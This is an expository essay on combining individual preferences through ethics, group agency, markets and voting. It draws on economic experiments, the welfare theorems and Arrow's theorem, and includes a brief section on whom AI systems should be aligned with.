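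Suppose that the tax would lower the utility of each of two smokers by 3 units and raise that of each of eight other people by 1. Suppose also that a unit means the same for all ten, which is a large assumption. Mara, one of the smokers, would lose 3 units, but someone with an equal chance of being any of the ten could expect to gain (8 × 1 − 2 × 3)/10 = 0.2. If Mara cares only about herself, she has a subjective preference against the tax and an ethical preference for it.

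Ethical preferences needn't be altruistic. Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, give a formula from which this follows. Suppose a project brings person *p* a benefit *x*ₚ at a cost *c*ₚ, and everyone gives each other person's net gain a weight *a*, where their own has a weight of 1. Someone who might turn out to be any of *N* people then expects

(1/*N*) × (1 + (*N* − 1)*a*) × Σ(*x*ₚ − *c*ₚ).

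Each person's net gain counts once for the chance of being that person, and *N* − 1 times, with weight *a*, for the chances of being someone else who cares about them. The weight changes the size of the total but not its sign, so an egoist, whose *a* is 0, supports exactly the same projects as a devoted altruist. This holds only if people care equally about everyone else, and about others' costs as much as their benefits.

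Beeson (2020), in *The Value of Public Goods in Altruistic Societies*, tested the idea in a laboratory. Participants in groups of four each had money and a risk of losing some or all of it, and they bid for insurance that would cover the whole group. The experimenter then drew a price at random, and the group bought the insurance if a majority had bid at least that much. When people knew their own risk before bidding, their bids fitted a model in which they also cared about the others' money. When they learned it only afterwards, their bids were indistinguishable from self-interested bids, as the formula predicts. Failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none, but the result fits the idea that uncertainty about one's own position can have the same effect as altruism.

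The philosopher Mark Sagoff doubts that the second ranking is a preference at all. In *The Economy of the Earth* (1988), he describes asking his students about Disney's plan for a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Few of them wanted to visit the wilderness and many would have enjoyed the resort, yet they overwhelmingly thought building it would be wrong. According to Sagoff, the students had wants as consumers, but as citizens they judged what "we" should do. Such a judgment can be mistaken and needs reasons. He therefore considers it a category mistake to ask how much money the judgment is worth to them, like settling a trial by asking the jurors what they would pay for a conviction.

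Sagoff is right that the students made a judgment, but presumably each of them also wanted the valley left alone. That wish is an individual's preference about a collective matter, and so is Mara's wish for the tax. Neither wish becomes a group's preference just because the person who has it is thinking as a citizen.

### Drivers, shoppers and voters

Sagoff's students answered informally. Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of Time*, measured the difference by surveying 719 people in the Netherlands who drove to work at least three days a week. Each person made 16 choices in one of eight versions of the questionnaire.

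In the consumer version, people chose between their usual route and one that was, for example, 11 minutes faster but cost 60 cents more. In the citizen version, they said whether the government should widen a road they used, which would save them the same 11 minutes and cost 60 cents per trip from taxes already collected. Total taxes would not rise, but less money would be left for other projects. People valued each minute saved at 5.0 cents as consumers and 10.3 cents as citizens.

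Cost put people off about equally in both versions, but the time saved counted for nearly twice as much in the citizen version. Mouter and Chorus therefore conclude that people were not simply freer with tax money. That inference assumes that people's answers were equally erratic in both versions. Their method estimates the trade-off between time and money more reliably than the weight of either alone.

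Concern for other drivers didn't explain the higher figure either. Telling people that 100,000 others would save the same amount of time raised the value only from 10.3 to 10.8 cents, a difference that could be due to chance. But people did put some value on a road they would never use. When asked about a single payment, they would have the government spend €7.51 per taxpayer for each minute it cut from strangers' journeys, but would give €1.12 of their own money.

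Someone who supports a tax for a road but won't donate toward it could be acting on a single ranking rather than two. The tax commits every taxpayer, and the total pays for the road, whereas a donation commits only the donor, who may doubt that it will pay for much. That person could consistently rank "everyone pays and the road is built" first, "nobody pays" second, and "I pay and little happens" last.

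The same question arises about eggs. In 2008, about 64% of Californian voters approved a ban on eggs from caged hens, even though most shoppers were buying them. *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs* (Paul, Lusk and colleagues, 2019) reproduced this contradiction with real food and money. People could buy a cookie made with cage-free eggs, a cheaper one made with eggs from caged hens, a snack without animal products, or nothing. They then voted on whether to ban the cheaper cookie for their group. In the basic version of the experiment, about 80% of those who had just chosen the cheaper cookie voted to ban it.

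Lusk considers possible explanations in *Why don't we vote like we shop?*. Some shoppers may not have known which eggs they were buying, and clear labels did narrow the gap. But even with clear labels, the share of people voting for the ban was 15 to 20 percentage points higher than the cage-free share of purchases. If people voted for the ban because it would affect more hens than a single purchase could, the gap should have been wider in groups of about fifty than in groups of about five, but it was wider in the small groups. This counts against the single-ranking explanation, at least in its simplest form, and leaves Lusk with the possibility that people have different preferences when they shop and when they vote.

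People's reasons suggest that some of the difference lies in their beliefs. *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?* (Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee, 2017) found that people gave safety substantially more weight, compared with travel time, when they chose as citizens than when they chose as drivers. In *The consumer-citizen duality*, the same researchers asked people why. Some thought that their own risk of an accident was below average or under their control. They could prefer safety to speed in both roles and still choose the fast road for themselves, much as Tony's false belief about a closed restaurant led him to a pizzeria he didn't prefer. Others thought that a government has a duty of care, or that it should build safer roads because drivers will choose the fastest ones. These people have a single view, in which drivers and governments have different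 tasks.

The framing of a choice affects what people choose. It remains an open question whether people have two total rankings, or one ranking with different beliefs about what each choice will do. In either case, the rankings belong to individuals.

### What a group's preference could be

If Mara and her two neighbours all want their wood left standing, they may have three individual preferences or one preference as a group. Which it is depends on what makes a preference belong to a group, and there are several views on that.

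On the least demanding view, a group's preference is a summary of its members' rankings. If two owners want to keep the wood and one wants to sell it, then under majority rule the group prefers to keep it. Nobody needs to think about the group's preference, and the owners need not have met. But the summary depends on the rule that produces it, and Arrow proved that no rule meeting a few modest conditions always gives a consistent ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some readers take this to show that government by the will of the people is an illusion.

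Other philosophers think that a real group preference requires a shared attitude. Margaret Gilbert argues that people who decide something together are jointly committed to acting as a single body would. If the three owners have agreed to keep the wood, Mara may privately want to sell, but she can't cancel the agreement by changing her mind, and the others are entitled to rebuke her if she quietly invites a timber merchant. Raimo Tuomela distinguishes wanting something in the "I-mode", for oneself, from wanting it in the "we-mode", as a member of a group committed to a common aim. Three people who each want the wood to stand, and know this about one another, may still all want it in the I-mode.

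The economist Michael Bacharach thought that asking what "we" should do can also change how people reason. Suppose that Mara and a neighbour must each choose, without talking, whether to replant the north or south side of the wood. Each gains 2 if both choose north, 1 if both choose south, and nothing if they choose differently. Although north seems the obvious choice, if Mara asks, "What should I do?", she should choose it only if she expects her neighbour to, and his choice depends in the same way on what he expects from her. If each asks, "What should *we* do?", the answer is for both to choose north, and each then does their part. The group's ranking guides both people's actions, although it exists only in their heads.

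In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit make the strongest claim, that some organised groups are agents in their own right, with beliefs and preferences that may differ from those of most of their members. Their main argument rests on a puzzle that legal scholars discovered in courts and Pettit named the discursive dilemma. In one example, three judges must decide whether a defendant owes damages. By law, the defendant owes them if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it.

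| | Valid contract? | Contract broken? | Damages owed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the court votes on the conclusion, the defendant pays nothing, and the court can't explain why without contradicting what most of its judges believe about the contract. If it votes on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, the defendant pays, although two of the three judges think this is wrong.

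What happened with the judges' judgments can also happen with preferences. Suppose the owners have agreed to keep the wood if the trees are healthy and the upkeep is affordable, and to sell it otherwise. If they divide as the judges did and settle each premise by majority, their association will decide to keep the wood, hire a forester and turn away buyers, although two of its three members would rather sell. A group that has to give reasons, and stick to them from one year to the next, can't always follow the majority on every question. List and Pettit conclude that such a group has a mind of its own.

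In a 1954 reply to Arrow, the economist James Buchanan argued that only individuals have preferences and aims. He thought that calling a society's choices rational or irrational treats the society as an organism that exists apart from its members. On this view, inconsistent majority votes don't reveal a fault in "society's preferences", just as a market isn't faulty because no single person planned its prices.

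List and Pettit can grant much of this. They don't claim that a group has anything beyond its members and the ways they are organised, and a group's attitudes wouldn't change unless a member's attitudes or the procedure did. But one can't replace "the association wants to keep the wood" with "most of the owners want to keep it", because the second statement is false. A timber merchant who went by what most of the owners wanted would wrongly expect to buy the timber. Buchanan might answer that the merchant needs to know only what each owner thinks about the trees and the upkeep, and how they vote. This is true of the wood, but the method is hopeless for predicting what a large company or a state will do.

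Having preferences is also different from having interests that matter in themselves. Harsanyi's theorem on adding up preferences makes the general good depend only on the good of individuals, and he refused to appeal to the separate interests of a "superindividual state", a phrase of his quoted in *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. One can agree with Harsanyi and still say that a state prefers one treaty to another. Buchanan's objection is strongest against people who infer from a group's preferences that it has interests that matter in themselves.

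### Serving one party or serving everyone

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) applies the distinction between individual and group preferences to AI systems. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, who may be a person or an organisation. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

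In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network to keep users engaged, and the system makes them more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed to learn this, the system was not directly aligned, since he gave it too narrow a version of what he wanted. If he learns of it and carries on, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. Only Mark's preferences differ between the two cases. Better engineering might solve the first problem, but not the second, because there Mark's goals conflict with other people's.

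The distinction requires society to have goals. Korinek and Balwit accept that society has no complete ranking, so they use a partial one that contains only the comparisons on which people agree or nearly agree. For example, everyone may prefer *A* to *B* and *C* but disagree about whether *B* is better than *C*. A system violates social alignment only if it makes a choice that society generally agrees it should not make. This is a group preference of the summary kind, and it contains fewer comparisons as the group grows. A company's staff, owners and suppliers may all want it to beat a rival, whereas the whole country agrees only that both companies should compete within the law. The definition gives a system no guidance on the questions that divide people most.

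### Do collective values contain less?

Jessica Taylor, who has worked on AI alignment, thinks that aliens trying to learn what humans value would learn much more from studying individuals than from studying what humans have produced collectively, such as legal codes, religious laws and the protocols that let computers communicate. Internet protocols, for example, require a particular form of reply to a connection request. Nobody cares deeply about the form, but the rule exists so that people who want different things can use the same network. Taylor argues that collective values are mostly like this. They needn't contain everything that people care about, because people will pursue those things for themselves.

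The wood and the court partly support her. One can work out the court's verdict from its procedure and the three judges' opinions, but not the opinions from the verdict, because a summary loses information. But old groups also retain decisions that no living member made. A court follows precedents set by dead judges, so its present members' opinions are not enough to predict what it will decide. The aliens would also have to study the right behavior in individuals, since Californians' shopping alone would not show how they vote on hens.

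Taylor also argues that collective values are more likely to be spiteful. Suppose a competitor can spend 1 unit of energy to destroy 10 units of a rival's. The attacker always loses energy, so the attack can appeal only to someone who cares about their share of the total. If there are 100 competitors with 100 units each, an attacker's share falls from 1% to 99/9,989, or about 0.99%, because the other 98 benefit from the rival's loss without spending any energy. If there are only two teams with 100 units each, the attacking team's share rises from 50% to 99/189, or about 52%. Taylor points out that fights between two teams are common, as in war.

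The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to individuals as well as groups, because the result depends on the number of competitors. In this example, an attack raises the attacker's share whenever the attacker starts with more than one-eleventh of the total. Two people competing for one promotion are in the same position as two armies, and a hundred small tribes are in the same position as a hundred individuals. Groups matter because they can combine many competitors into a few sides. Even then, the member who gives up the unit is worse off, so the team must either force its members to attack or get them to care about the team's share. Many wars are also about land or plunder, which each raider may want for himself even if he needs an army to get it.

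Taylor's warning about the phrase "the common good" is more convincing. If everyone in a group claims to want only the common good, and the common good is whatever the members want, the phrase no longer refers to anything that anyone wanted in the first place.

### Preference falsification

People also misreport what they want because of what others might think. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). A person's private preference is the one they would express if nobody could reward or punish them for it, and their public preference is the one they express to others. When choosing what to express, they weigh the outcome they want, the approval or hostility they expect, and the discomfort of lying. In a large group, one person's stated preference rarely changes the outcome, so the expected approval or hostility can easily determine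 what they say.

Suppose ten villagers all privately dislike a custom. One will say so whatever the others do. Two more will speak once two people have spoken, and the other seven will each wait for a different number, from three to nine. The first villager speaks and nobody follows, so the custom would seem to a visitor to have 90% support. Now suppose one of the two villagers who were waiting for two people becomes slightly bolder and will speak after one. That makes two speakers, which is enough for the next villager to join them, and so on until all ten have spoken. Nobody's private opinion of the custom has changed. Kuran used this reasoning to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in Eastern Europe surprised almost everyone, including many who took part.

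A group's stated values are therefore poor evidence of what its members want, and the more uniform the statements are, the less an observer can tell whether the agreement is real. Taylor makes falsification part of her case for studying individuals, but it affects what individuals say too. A survey that asks villagers one at a time, with the neighbours listening, will get the same nine false answers. An answer's reliability depends on whether anyone can connect it with the person who gave it. If Mara tells her colleagues, who look down on smokers, that she supports the tobacco tax, this shows little about her own preference, and her secret ballot is much better evidence.

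## Combining preferences through markets

Mara has to pay for what she buys, so her purchases, like her secret ballot, are better evidence of what she wants than anything she tells her colleagues. Markets combine the purchases and sales of millions of people into one allocation of goods, without anyone having to vote, agree on a ranking or know what anyone else wants.

### How prices turn wants into an allocation

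Suppose five households each want a load of firewood, and five woodcutters each have one to sell. The households would pay at most €100, €80, €60, €40 and €20. The woodcutters would accept at least €20, €35, €50, €70 and €90. At a price of €30, four households want to buy but only one woodcutter will sell, so households that can't get wood offer more. At €75, two households want to buy and four woodcutters want to sell, so woodcutters with unsold wood lower their price. Between €50 and €60, the three households willing to pay most buy from three woodcutters, and nobody can gain by offering a different price.

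In a whole economy, this happens with every good at once. If a loaf of bread costs as much as two pints of milk, people who buy both will adjust their shopping until one more loaf is worth two more pints to them. Since everyone faces the same prices, they all end up willing to trade bread for milk at the same rate, so no two shoppers could both gain by swapping.

The households' bids reflect their wealth as well as their desire for firewood. The family that would pay only €40 may be colder than the one that would pay €100. To separate the two influences, suppose a person's utility is the logarithm of the money they have left, plus an amount *b* if they get the wood. The most that someone with income *m* would pay is then

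*m* × (1 − e⁻ᵇ).

If *b* is 0.1, this is about 9.5% of income, or €95 for someone with €1,000 and €9.50 for someone with €100. If we can compare their utilities, the two want the wood equally, but the richer one can bid ten times as much.

### The first welfare theorem

The main argument for markets as a way of combining preferences is the first welfare theorem. It concerns competitive equilibrium, in which people want to buy exactly as much of everything as others want to sell at the going prices. According to the theorem, no Pareto improvement is then possible. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes someone better off, by that person's own ranking, and no one worse off. Vilfredo Pareto stated a version of the theorem in 1906, and Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu later gave it its modern form. It assumes that

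- no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices;
- there is a market for everything people care about;
- people know what they are buying and selling;
- nobody's consumption or production directly affects anyone else;
- some small change in what they consume would always make each person better off.

To prove this, suppose another allocation would be better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's new basket of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's must cost at least as much as they spend now, since otherwise they could have bought it and had money left for something even better. So together, the new baskets cost more than everything the economy now supplies. But firms already produce whatever is worth most at those prices, so they can't supply the new baskets.

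An economy in which one person owns everything can be Pareto efficient, because feeding the others would leave the owner with less. The second welfare theorem, which needs stronger assumptions than the first, holds that a market can reach any Pareto-efficient allocation if the government first redistributes what people own. The redistribution must not change how much people work or save, and governments rarely know enough about individuals to design such a redistribution.

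Both theorems also rely on the preferences that people act on when they buy. If Mara buys cigarettes despite having planned not to, the market satisfies her short-term preference to smoke rather than her long-term preference not to.

### The weights that a market implies

In 1960, the economist Takashi Negishi showed that a competitive equilibrium divides goods in the same way as a planner who maximises a weighted sum of people's utilities, given the right weights. These weights are one way to describe how much each person's preferences count in a market.

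Suppose that Ann has an income of 90 and Ben an income of 10, that there are 100 units of goods costing 1 each, and that each person's utility is the logarithm of what they consume. In the market, Ann gets 90 units and Ben gets 10. A planner who chose the division would maximise

*w*ₐ × ln *x*ₐ + *w*ᵦ × ln *x*ᵦ,

where *x*ₐ and *x*ᵦ are Ann's and Ben's shares and *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are their weights. An extra unit adds about *w*ₐ/*x*ₐ if it goes to Ann and *w*ᵦ/*x*ᵦ if it goes to Ben, and the planner stops moving goods when these are equal. For that to happen at 90 and 10, Ann's weight must be nine times Ben's. With equal weights, the planner would give them 50 each. Moving a single unit from Ann to Ben would cost her 0.011 in utility and give him 0.095, but once her loss counts nine times it comes to 0.101, and the planner leaves the unit where it is.

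Nobody in the market chose these weights, which depend on what Ann and Ben earn and on how we measure utility. If Ann's utility were nine times the logarithm of her consumption, a planner with equal weights would also give her 90 units. Her purchases couldn't rule this out, because she would buy the same things either way. Anyone who objects that the market favours Ann is assuming, reasonably, that she and Ben benefit about equally from the same standard of living.

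Some economic models of climate change apply Negishi weights to whole regions of the world. This keeps large transfers from rich countries to poor ones out of the models' results, but it does so by building the existing distribution of income into the definition of the best policy.

### Why a market need not have a ranking

Negishi's weights describe one equilibrium at a time. They change with prices, because prices determine how much people's labour and possessions are worth. A market's overall behaviour may therefore not match any single ranking, even if everyone in it has consistent preferences.

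Suppose now that Ann owns ten apples and Ben owns ten pears. Ann's first priority is to have four pears, and beyond that she wants apples. Ben's first priority is to have four apples, and beyond that he wants pears.

| Price of an apple | Ann wants | Ben wants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pear | 6 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 6 pears | 10 apples, 10 pears |
| 2 pears | 8 apples, 4 pears | 4 apples, 2 pears | 12 apples, 6 pears |

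These totals would be contradictory if they were one person's choices. When an apple costs one pear, the person rejects the basket of 12 apples and 6 pears, even though it is the cheaper of the two. When an apple costs two pears, the baskets cost the same, and the person chooses the one they rejected before. The totals change this way because a higher price for apples makes Ann richer and Ben poorer, and Ann spends her gains on apples.

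In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved that such examples can take almost any form. If there are at least as many people as goods, the gap between demand and supply can vary with prices in almost any way. The main restrictions are that the gap must vary without jumps and depend only on relative prices, and that the total value of what people want to buy must equal the total value of what they have to sell. Alan Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch later showed that this remains true even if everyone has the same preferences, provided their incomes differ.

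A market may therefore have several equilibria, which favour different people, and it may not reach any of them. Ann and Ben's market clears when an apple costs one pear. If the price rises above that, they want more than the ten apples available, and if sellers respond by raising the price further, the shortage gets worse. The theorem establishes only what can happen, and demand in real markets may be much more regular. But any regularity must come from facts about people's tastes and incomes, because individual consistency doesn't guarantee it.

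### What prices leave out

The price Mara pays for cigarettes does not include the harm her smoke does to her son. The first welfare theorem assumes there are no such effects on third parties. A tax equal to the harm can make her take that harm into account, and neighbours can sometimes pay each other to behave differently.

Markets also undersupply public goods, which people can enjoy without paying. Suppose a street lamp costs €60 and is worth €10 to each of ten households. All of them would gain if each paid €6. But no household will buy the lamp alone, and each would rather let the others pay for it.

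People not yet born can't bid in markets, but their wishes can have some influence through what investors expect them to pay. For example, an owner may keep a wood standing to sell it to a later generation. Their influence shrinks quickly with time, however. At an interest rate of 5%, a wood that will be worth €1 million in a century is worth about €7,600 today, so an owner who thinks only of money will sell the timber now for €8,000.

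Even a perfectly competitive market can miss Pareto improvements if generations continue forever. Each generation might gain by supporting its parents in old age and receiving the same support from its children, but nobody can sign a contract with children who don't exist yet.

### Interest rates as combined patience

How much a distant benefit counts in a market depends on the interest rate. This rate combines people's preferences, since it is the price at which the amount some people want to borrow equals the amount others want to lend.

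Suppose that Ann again earns 90 and Ben 10, this year and next year, with the same logarithmic utility as before. Ann is patient, with a discount factor of 0.98, and Ben is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.8. Ann will lend at any rate above about 2%, and Ben will borrow at any rate below 25%. If *q* is the price today of one unit next year, so that the interest rate is 1/*q* − 1, borrowing equals lending when

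1/(1 + *q*) = 0.9/(1 + 0.98) + 0.1/(1 + 0.8).

The numerators 0.9 and 0.1 are Ann's and Ben's shares of total income. The resulting interest rate is 4.1%, close to the lowest that Ann would accept. If they swapped incomes and kept their discount factors, the rate would be 22.5%. The market averages their patience, weighted by income. If they kept trading for many years, Ben's debts would shift more and more of the income to Ann, which would give her patience even more weight.

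Interest rates reflect more than patience. If everyone had a discount factor of 0.98 and expected to earn 2% more next year, the rate would again be about 4.1%, because people who expect to be richer also want to borrow. Real rates also depend on risk, central banks and the returns on investment, so we can't infer a society's patience from its interest rate. A loan taken out on impulse also pushes the rate up as much as one planned for months.

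### Traders who care about other people

So far, Ann and Ben have cared only about their own consumption. A market of altruists would often work in much the same way.

Dufwenberg, Heidhues and colleagues (2011), in *Other-Regarding Preferences in General Equilibrium*, worked out when people who care about others behave in a market exactly as if they were selfish. The condition is that their preferences be separable, meaning that how they rank goods for their own use doesn't depend on what others have. For example, Ann's utility might be

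*m* + β × (the average *m* of everyone else),

where *m* is a person's satisfaction with their own goods, and β here measures concern for others, not present bias. If β is positive, Ann is benevolent, and if it is negative, she is spiteful. But she is one shopper among millions, and whether she buys apples or pears has no noticeable effect on prices or on anyone else's *m*. The best she can do with her money at the shops is to buy what she likes. If everyone is like this, and nobody feels so guilty about being well off that they would rather consume less, prices and purchases are the same as among egoists with the same tastes.

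Ordinary shopping is therefore weak evidence that people are selfish. Ann may show her concern for others when she donates or votes, because these give her a way to act on it.

The result doesn't cover people who buy a coat because their friends have one, since their ranking of coats depends on what others own. Nor does it cover someone who buys cage-free eggs because she believes the purchase will spare a hen. *Do social preferences matter in competitive markets?* (Heidhues and Riedel, 2007) found that when outcomes are uncertain, people who care about others typically no longer behave as if they were selfish, and that their concern also changes what happens when there are public goods.

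Even where altruists and egoists trade identically, the market may serve the altruists worse. In an example adapted from Dufwenberg and colleagues, two rich people have one unit of food each, and a poor person has none. Each rich person values the poor person's food two-thirds as much as their own. If only one gives a unit, that person loses 1 and gains 2/3, so neither gives. If both give, each loses 1 and gains 4/3, and the poor person gains too. Neither the market nor private charity achieves this Pareto improvement. Both rich people would vote for a tax to fund the transfer, though neither would give voluntarily, just as the drivers would fund a stranger's road through taxes but not donations.

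Spite can have the opposite effect. Dufwenberg and colleagues imagine a "hateful society" of two people, each of whom minds the other's satisfaction twice as much as they enjoy their own. If they destroyed everything they owned, no Pareto improvement would be possible, because giving anything back to one or both would make at least one feel worse. To rule out such cases, Dufwenberg and colleagues assume that people can share any additional resources in a way that benefits everyone. Under this assumption, the second welfare theorem still holds, but the first does not.

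### Trading away the lives of mice

These models treat people's preferences as fixed. An older worry is that trading makes people care less about others. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) tested this in Bonn by offering people money to let a mouse die. The mice were left over from animal research, and laboratories would have killed them if not for the experiment. Participants watched a video of mice being gassed. The researchers bought and looked after the mice that participants saved.

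In an experiment by Falk and Szech, 46% of the 124 people who decided alone took €10 and let their mouse die. Other participants bargained in buyer-seller pairs over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they agreed. The experimenters had told the sellers that the mouse was in their care, and 72% of them were willing to accept €10 or less. In a larger market with seven buyers and nine sellers, 76% were. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) puts the sellers' price in that market at only €5. Decisions about morally neutral goods differed much less between the settings. Falk and Szech concluded that markets erode moral values.

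Breyer and Weimann (2014), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reply that the people who decided alone were the ones in a typical market, because a shopper choosing between ordinary and fair-trade chocolate faces a fixed price and doesn't bargain. They also point out that the share of mice killed was almost the same among individuals (45.9%) and pairs (47.7%). But a mouse in the paired setting died only if two people agreed, so a similar death rate could still mean that each person was more willing to let it die. Falk and Szech multiplied 45.9% by itself to estimate that only 21% would have died if people's morals had stayed the same. That figure is too low, because someone who wants €15 can make a deal with someone who will accept €5, but Breyer and Weimann don't calculate a better one.

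A more serious problem is that the individuals decided once, whereas the traders had ten rounds, and the researchers classified each trader by the lowest price they would accept in any round. Bartling, Fehr and Ozdemir (2023), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two differences. Their participants in Zurich could take up to 20 Swiss francs or let the experimenters donate 60 francs for surgery on a leprosy patient in India. The shares willing to take 10 francs or less were:

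| | One decision | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No market | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing a single decision outside the market with ten rounds inside it reproduced the original finding, but the market made almost no difference when the number of rounds was the same. With ten rounds, one lapse was enough to put someone in the less moral group. When Bartling and colleagues used each person's median price instead, the share in that group after ten rounds fell to about 57%, both with and without a market. The original experiment therefore doesn't show that markets erode morals, though they still might.

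The low price in the larger market is also doubtful evidence. With nine sellers competing for seven buyers, sellers have to undercut each other regardless of how they feel about the mice. *Where to look for the morals in markets?* (Sutter, Huber and colleagues, 2019) found that moral concern reduces the number of trades, while prices depend mostly on how the market is set up.

In all of these markets, a trader could usually prevent some harm by refusing a deal, but refusing to buy a cheap flight rarely prevents any. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman set up markets in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When people could trade only one unit each, 16% tried to make trades that earned them very little and did comparatively great harm. When any trader could supply the whole market, so that others could replace anyone who held back, 83%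 tried to. Yet people in both markets considered such trades about equally inappropriate. Traders who had reason to believe that others would step in traded more. This fits the account of the altruistic shopper, who acts selfishly because her restraint would change nothing, although people may also use that thought as an excuse.

### Forty-five experiments on competition

The dispute over the mice shows how much a result can depend on one experiment's design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) therefore had 45 teams independently design online experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour, and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the experiments. In one design, people reported how many puzzles they had solved, and in the competitive version they earned a bonus for reporting more than a rival. In another, people competed for £10 by positioning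 sliders on a screen, then decided how much of 50 pence to give to charity.

On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time. Four designs produced strong evidence of harm, and one produced strong evidence of improvement. The differences between designs were much larger than chance would produce. Huber and colleagues calculate that an experiment chosen at random from the 45 could plausibly show anything from a moderate harm (−0.48) to a smaller benefit (0.31). The half of the designs that the teams rated highest for quality showed no clear overall effect.

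These were online experiments among strangers, and competing for a bonus differs from buying and selling. The effects may also vary by country. Chen and Reinhart (2025), in *Markets and morality*, randomly assigned workers in several countries to different market conditions. In the low-income countries, paying workers by how they ranked against others strengthened their commitment to moral rules, especially in their attitudes to outsiders.

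## Combining preferences through votes and governments

In the market where Ann earned nine times as much as Ben, her preferences counted for nine times as much as his. In an election, each has one vote. But a vote carries less information than a purchase. Someone who pays €95 for firewood must want it more than anything else they could buy for €95, whereas a ballot doesn't show how much the voter cares.

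### Majority rule and its cycles

Majority rule compares two options by counting how many people rank each above the other. In 1952, the mathematician Kenneth May proved that for two options it is the only rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and lets a single voter break a tie. But majority rule ignores how strongly people prefer one option to the other. If a tax gives seven people a benefit they barely notice and causes three others to lose their jobs, it passes by seven votes to three.

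A different problem appears with three options. Suppose Mara and her neighbours, Petra and Jonas, can keep their wood untouched, thin it by felling some trees, or sell it. Mara wants as many trees left as possible. Petra wants some income from the wood, and would rather sell it than pay for its upkeep and get nothing back. Jonas wants to sell, but if he can't, he would rather leave the trees alone so that the wood fetches a better price later.

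| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | Keep | Thin | Sell |
| Petra | Thin | Sell | Keep |
| Jonas | Sell | Keep | Thin |

Mara and Jonas prefer keeping over thinning, Mara and Petra prefer thinning over selling, and Petra and Jonas prefer selling over keeping. Every option loses to another by two votes to one. Each owner has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described such cycles in 1785.

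If three voters each picked one of the six possible rankings at random, 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 5.6%, would produce a cycle. With a very large number of voters, the figure rises to nearly 9%. But real voters' views usually overlap in ways that make cycles rarer.

When there is a cycle, the order of voting decides the result. If the owners first choose between keeping and thinning the wood, and then between the winner and selling, they sell it. If they start with thinning against selling, they keep it, and if they start with selling against keeping, they thin it. The option that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three results without changing anyone's preferences.

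### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked whether some other rule could do better. He looked for a rule that takes each person's ranking of the options and produces a ranking for the group, and he wanted it to meet five conditions:

- it works for any combination of rankings that people might have;
- it always produces a complete ranking, possibly with ties but never with a cycle;
- if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group;
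- no one is a dictator, whose preferences the group follows whatever everyone else wants;
- the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

The last condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that if there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority rule meets every condition except the second.

The conflict comes from the same three rankings that produced the cycle. If the owners' rule lets Mara and Petra have their way whenever they agree, the group must prefer thinning to selling, because they both do. Only Mara prefers keeping to selling, so if the group sides with her, she has overruled both of the others. If it doesn't, it ranks selling at least as high as keeping. Since it ranks thinning above selling, it must then rank thinning above keeping. But only Petra prefers thinning to keeping, so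 she has overruled both of the others.

If it was Mara, then by independence the group must rank keeping above selling whenever she prefers keeping and the other two prefer selling, whatever any of them thinks of thinning. This also gives her power over other pairs. Suppose Mara ranks keeping first, selling second and thinning last, while the other two rank selling first. The group puts keeping above selling because of Mara, and selling above thinning because everyone does. It must therefore put keeping above thinning, even if the other two prefer thinning to keeping. Repeating this step for the remaining pairs shows that Mara is a dictator.

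The argument works for any number of voters. By the third condition, all the voters together can always get their way. Whenever we split a group that can get its way into two parts, one part can do so without the other, so we can keep splitting until only one person remains.

### Ways out

One solution is to drop the first condition and consider only some combinations of rankings. Suppose five voters' ideal tobacco taxes are €0, €1, €2, €4 and €5 a packet, and each voter likes a tax less the further it is from their ideal. A tax of €2 then beats any higher tax with the votes of the three people who want €2 or less, and any lower tax with the votes of the three who want €2 or more. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that when an odd number of voters have preferences of this kind, which he called single-peaked, majority rule never produces a cycle and the middle voter's ideal wins. The owners' cycle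 depends on Jonas, who prefers both extremes to thinning. If thinning were his second choice, it would beat both other options.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that discussion sometimes brings people's rankings closer to this pattern. But the pattern requires everyone to judge the options along one line. If voters care about both the size of the tax and what the government spends it on, there is usually no middle voter. Richard McKelvey showed in 1976 that whoever sets the agenda could then usually lead a majority, one vote at a time, from almost any policy to almost any other.

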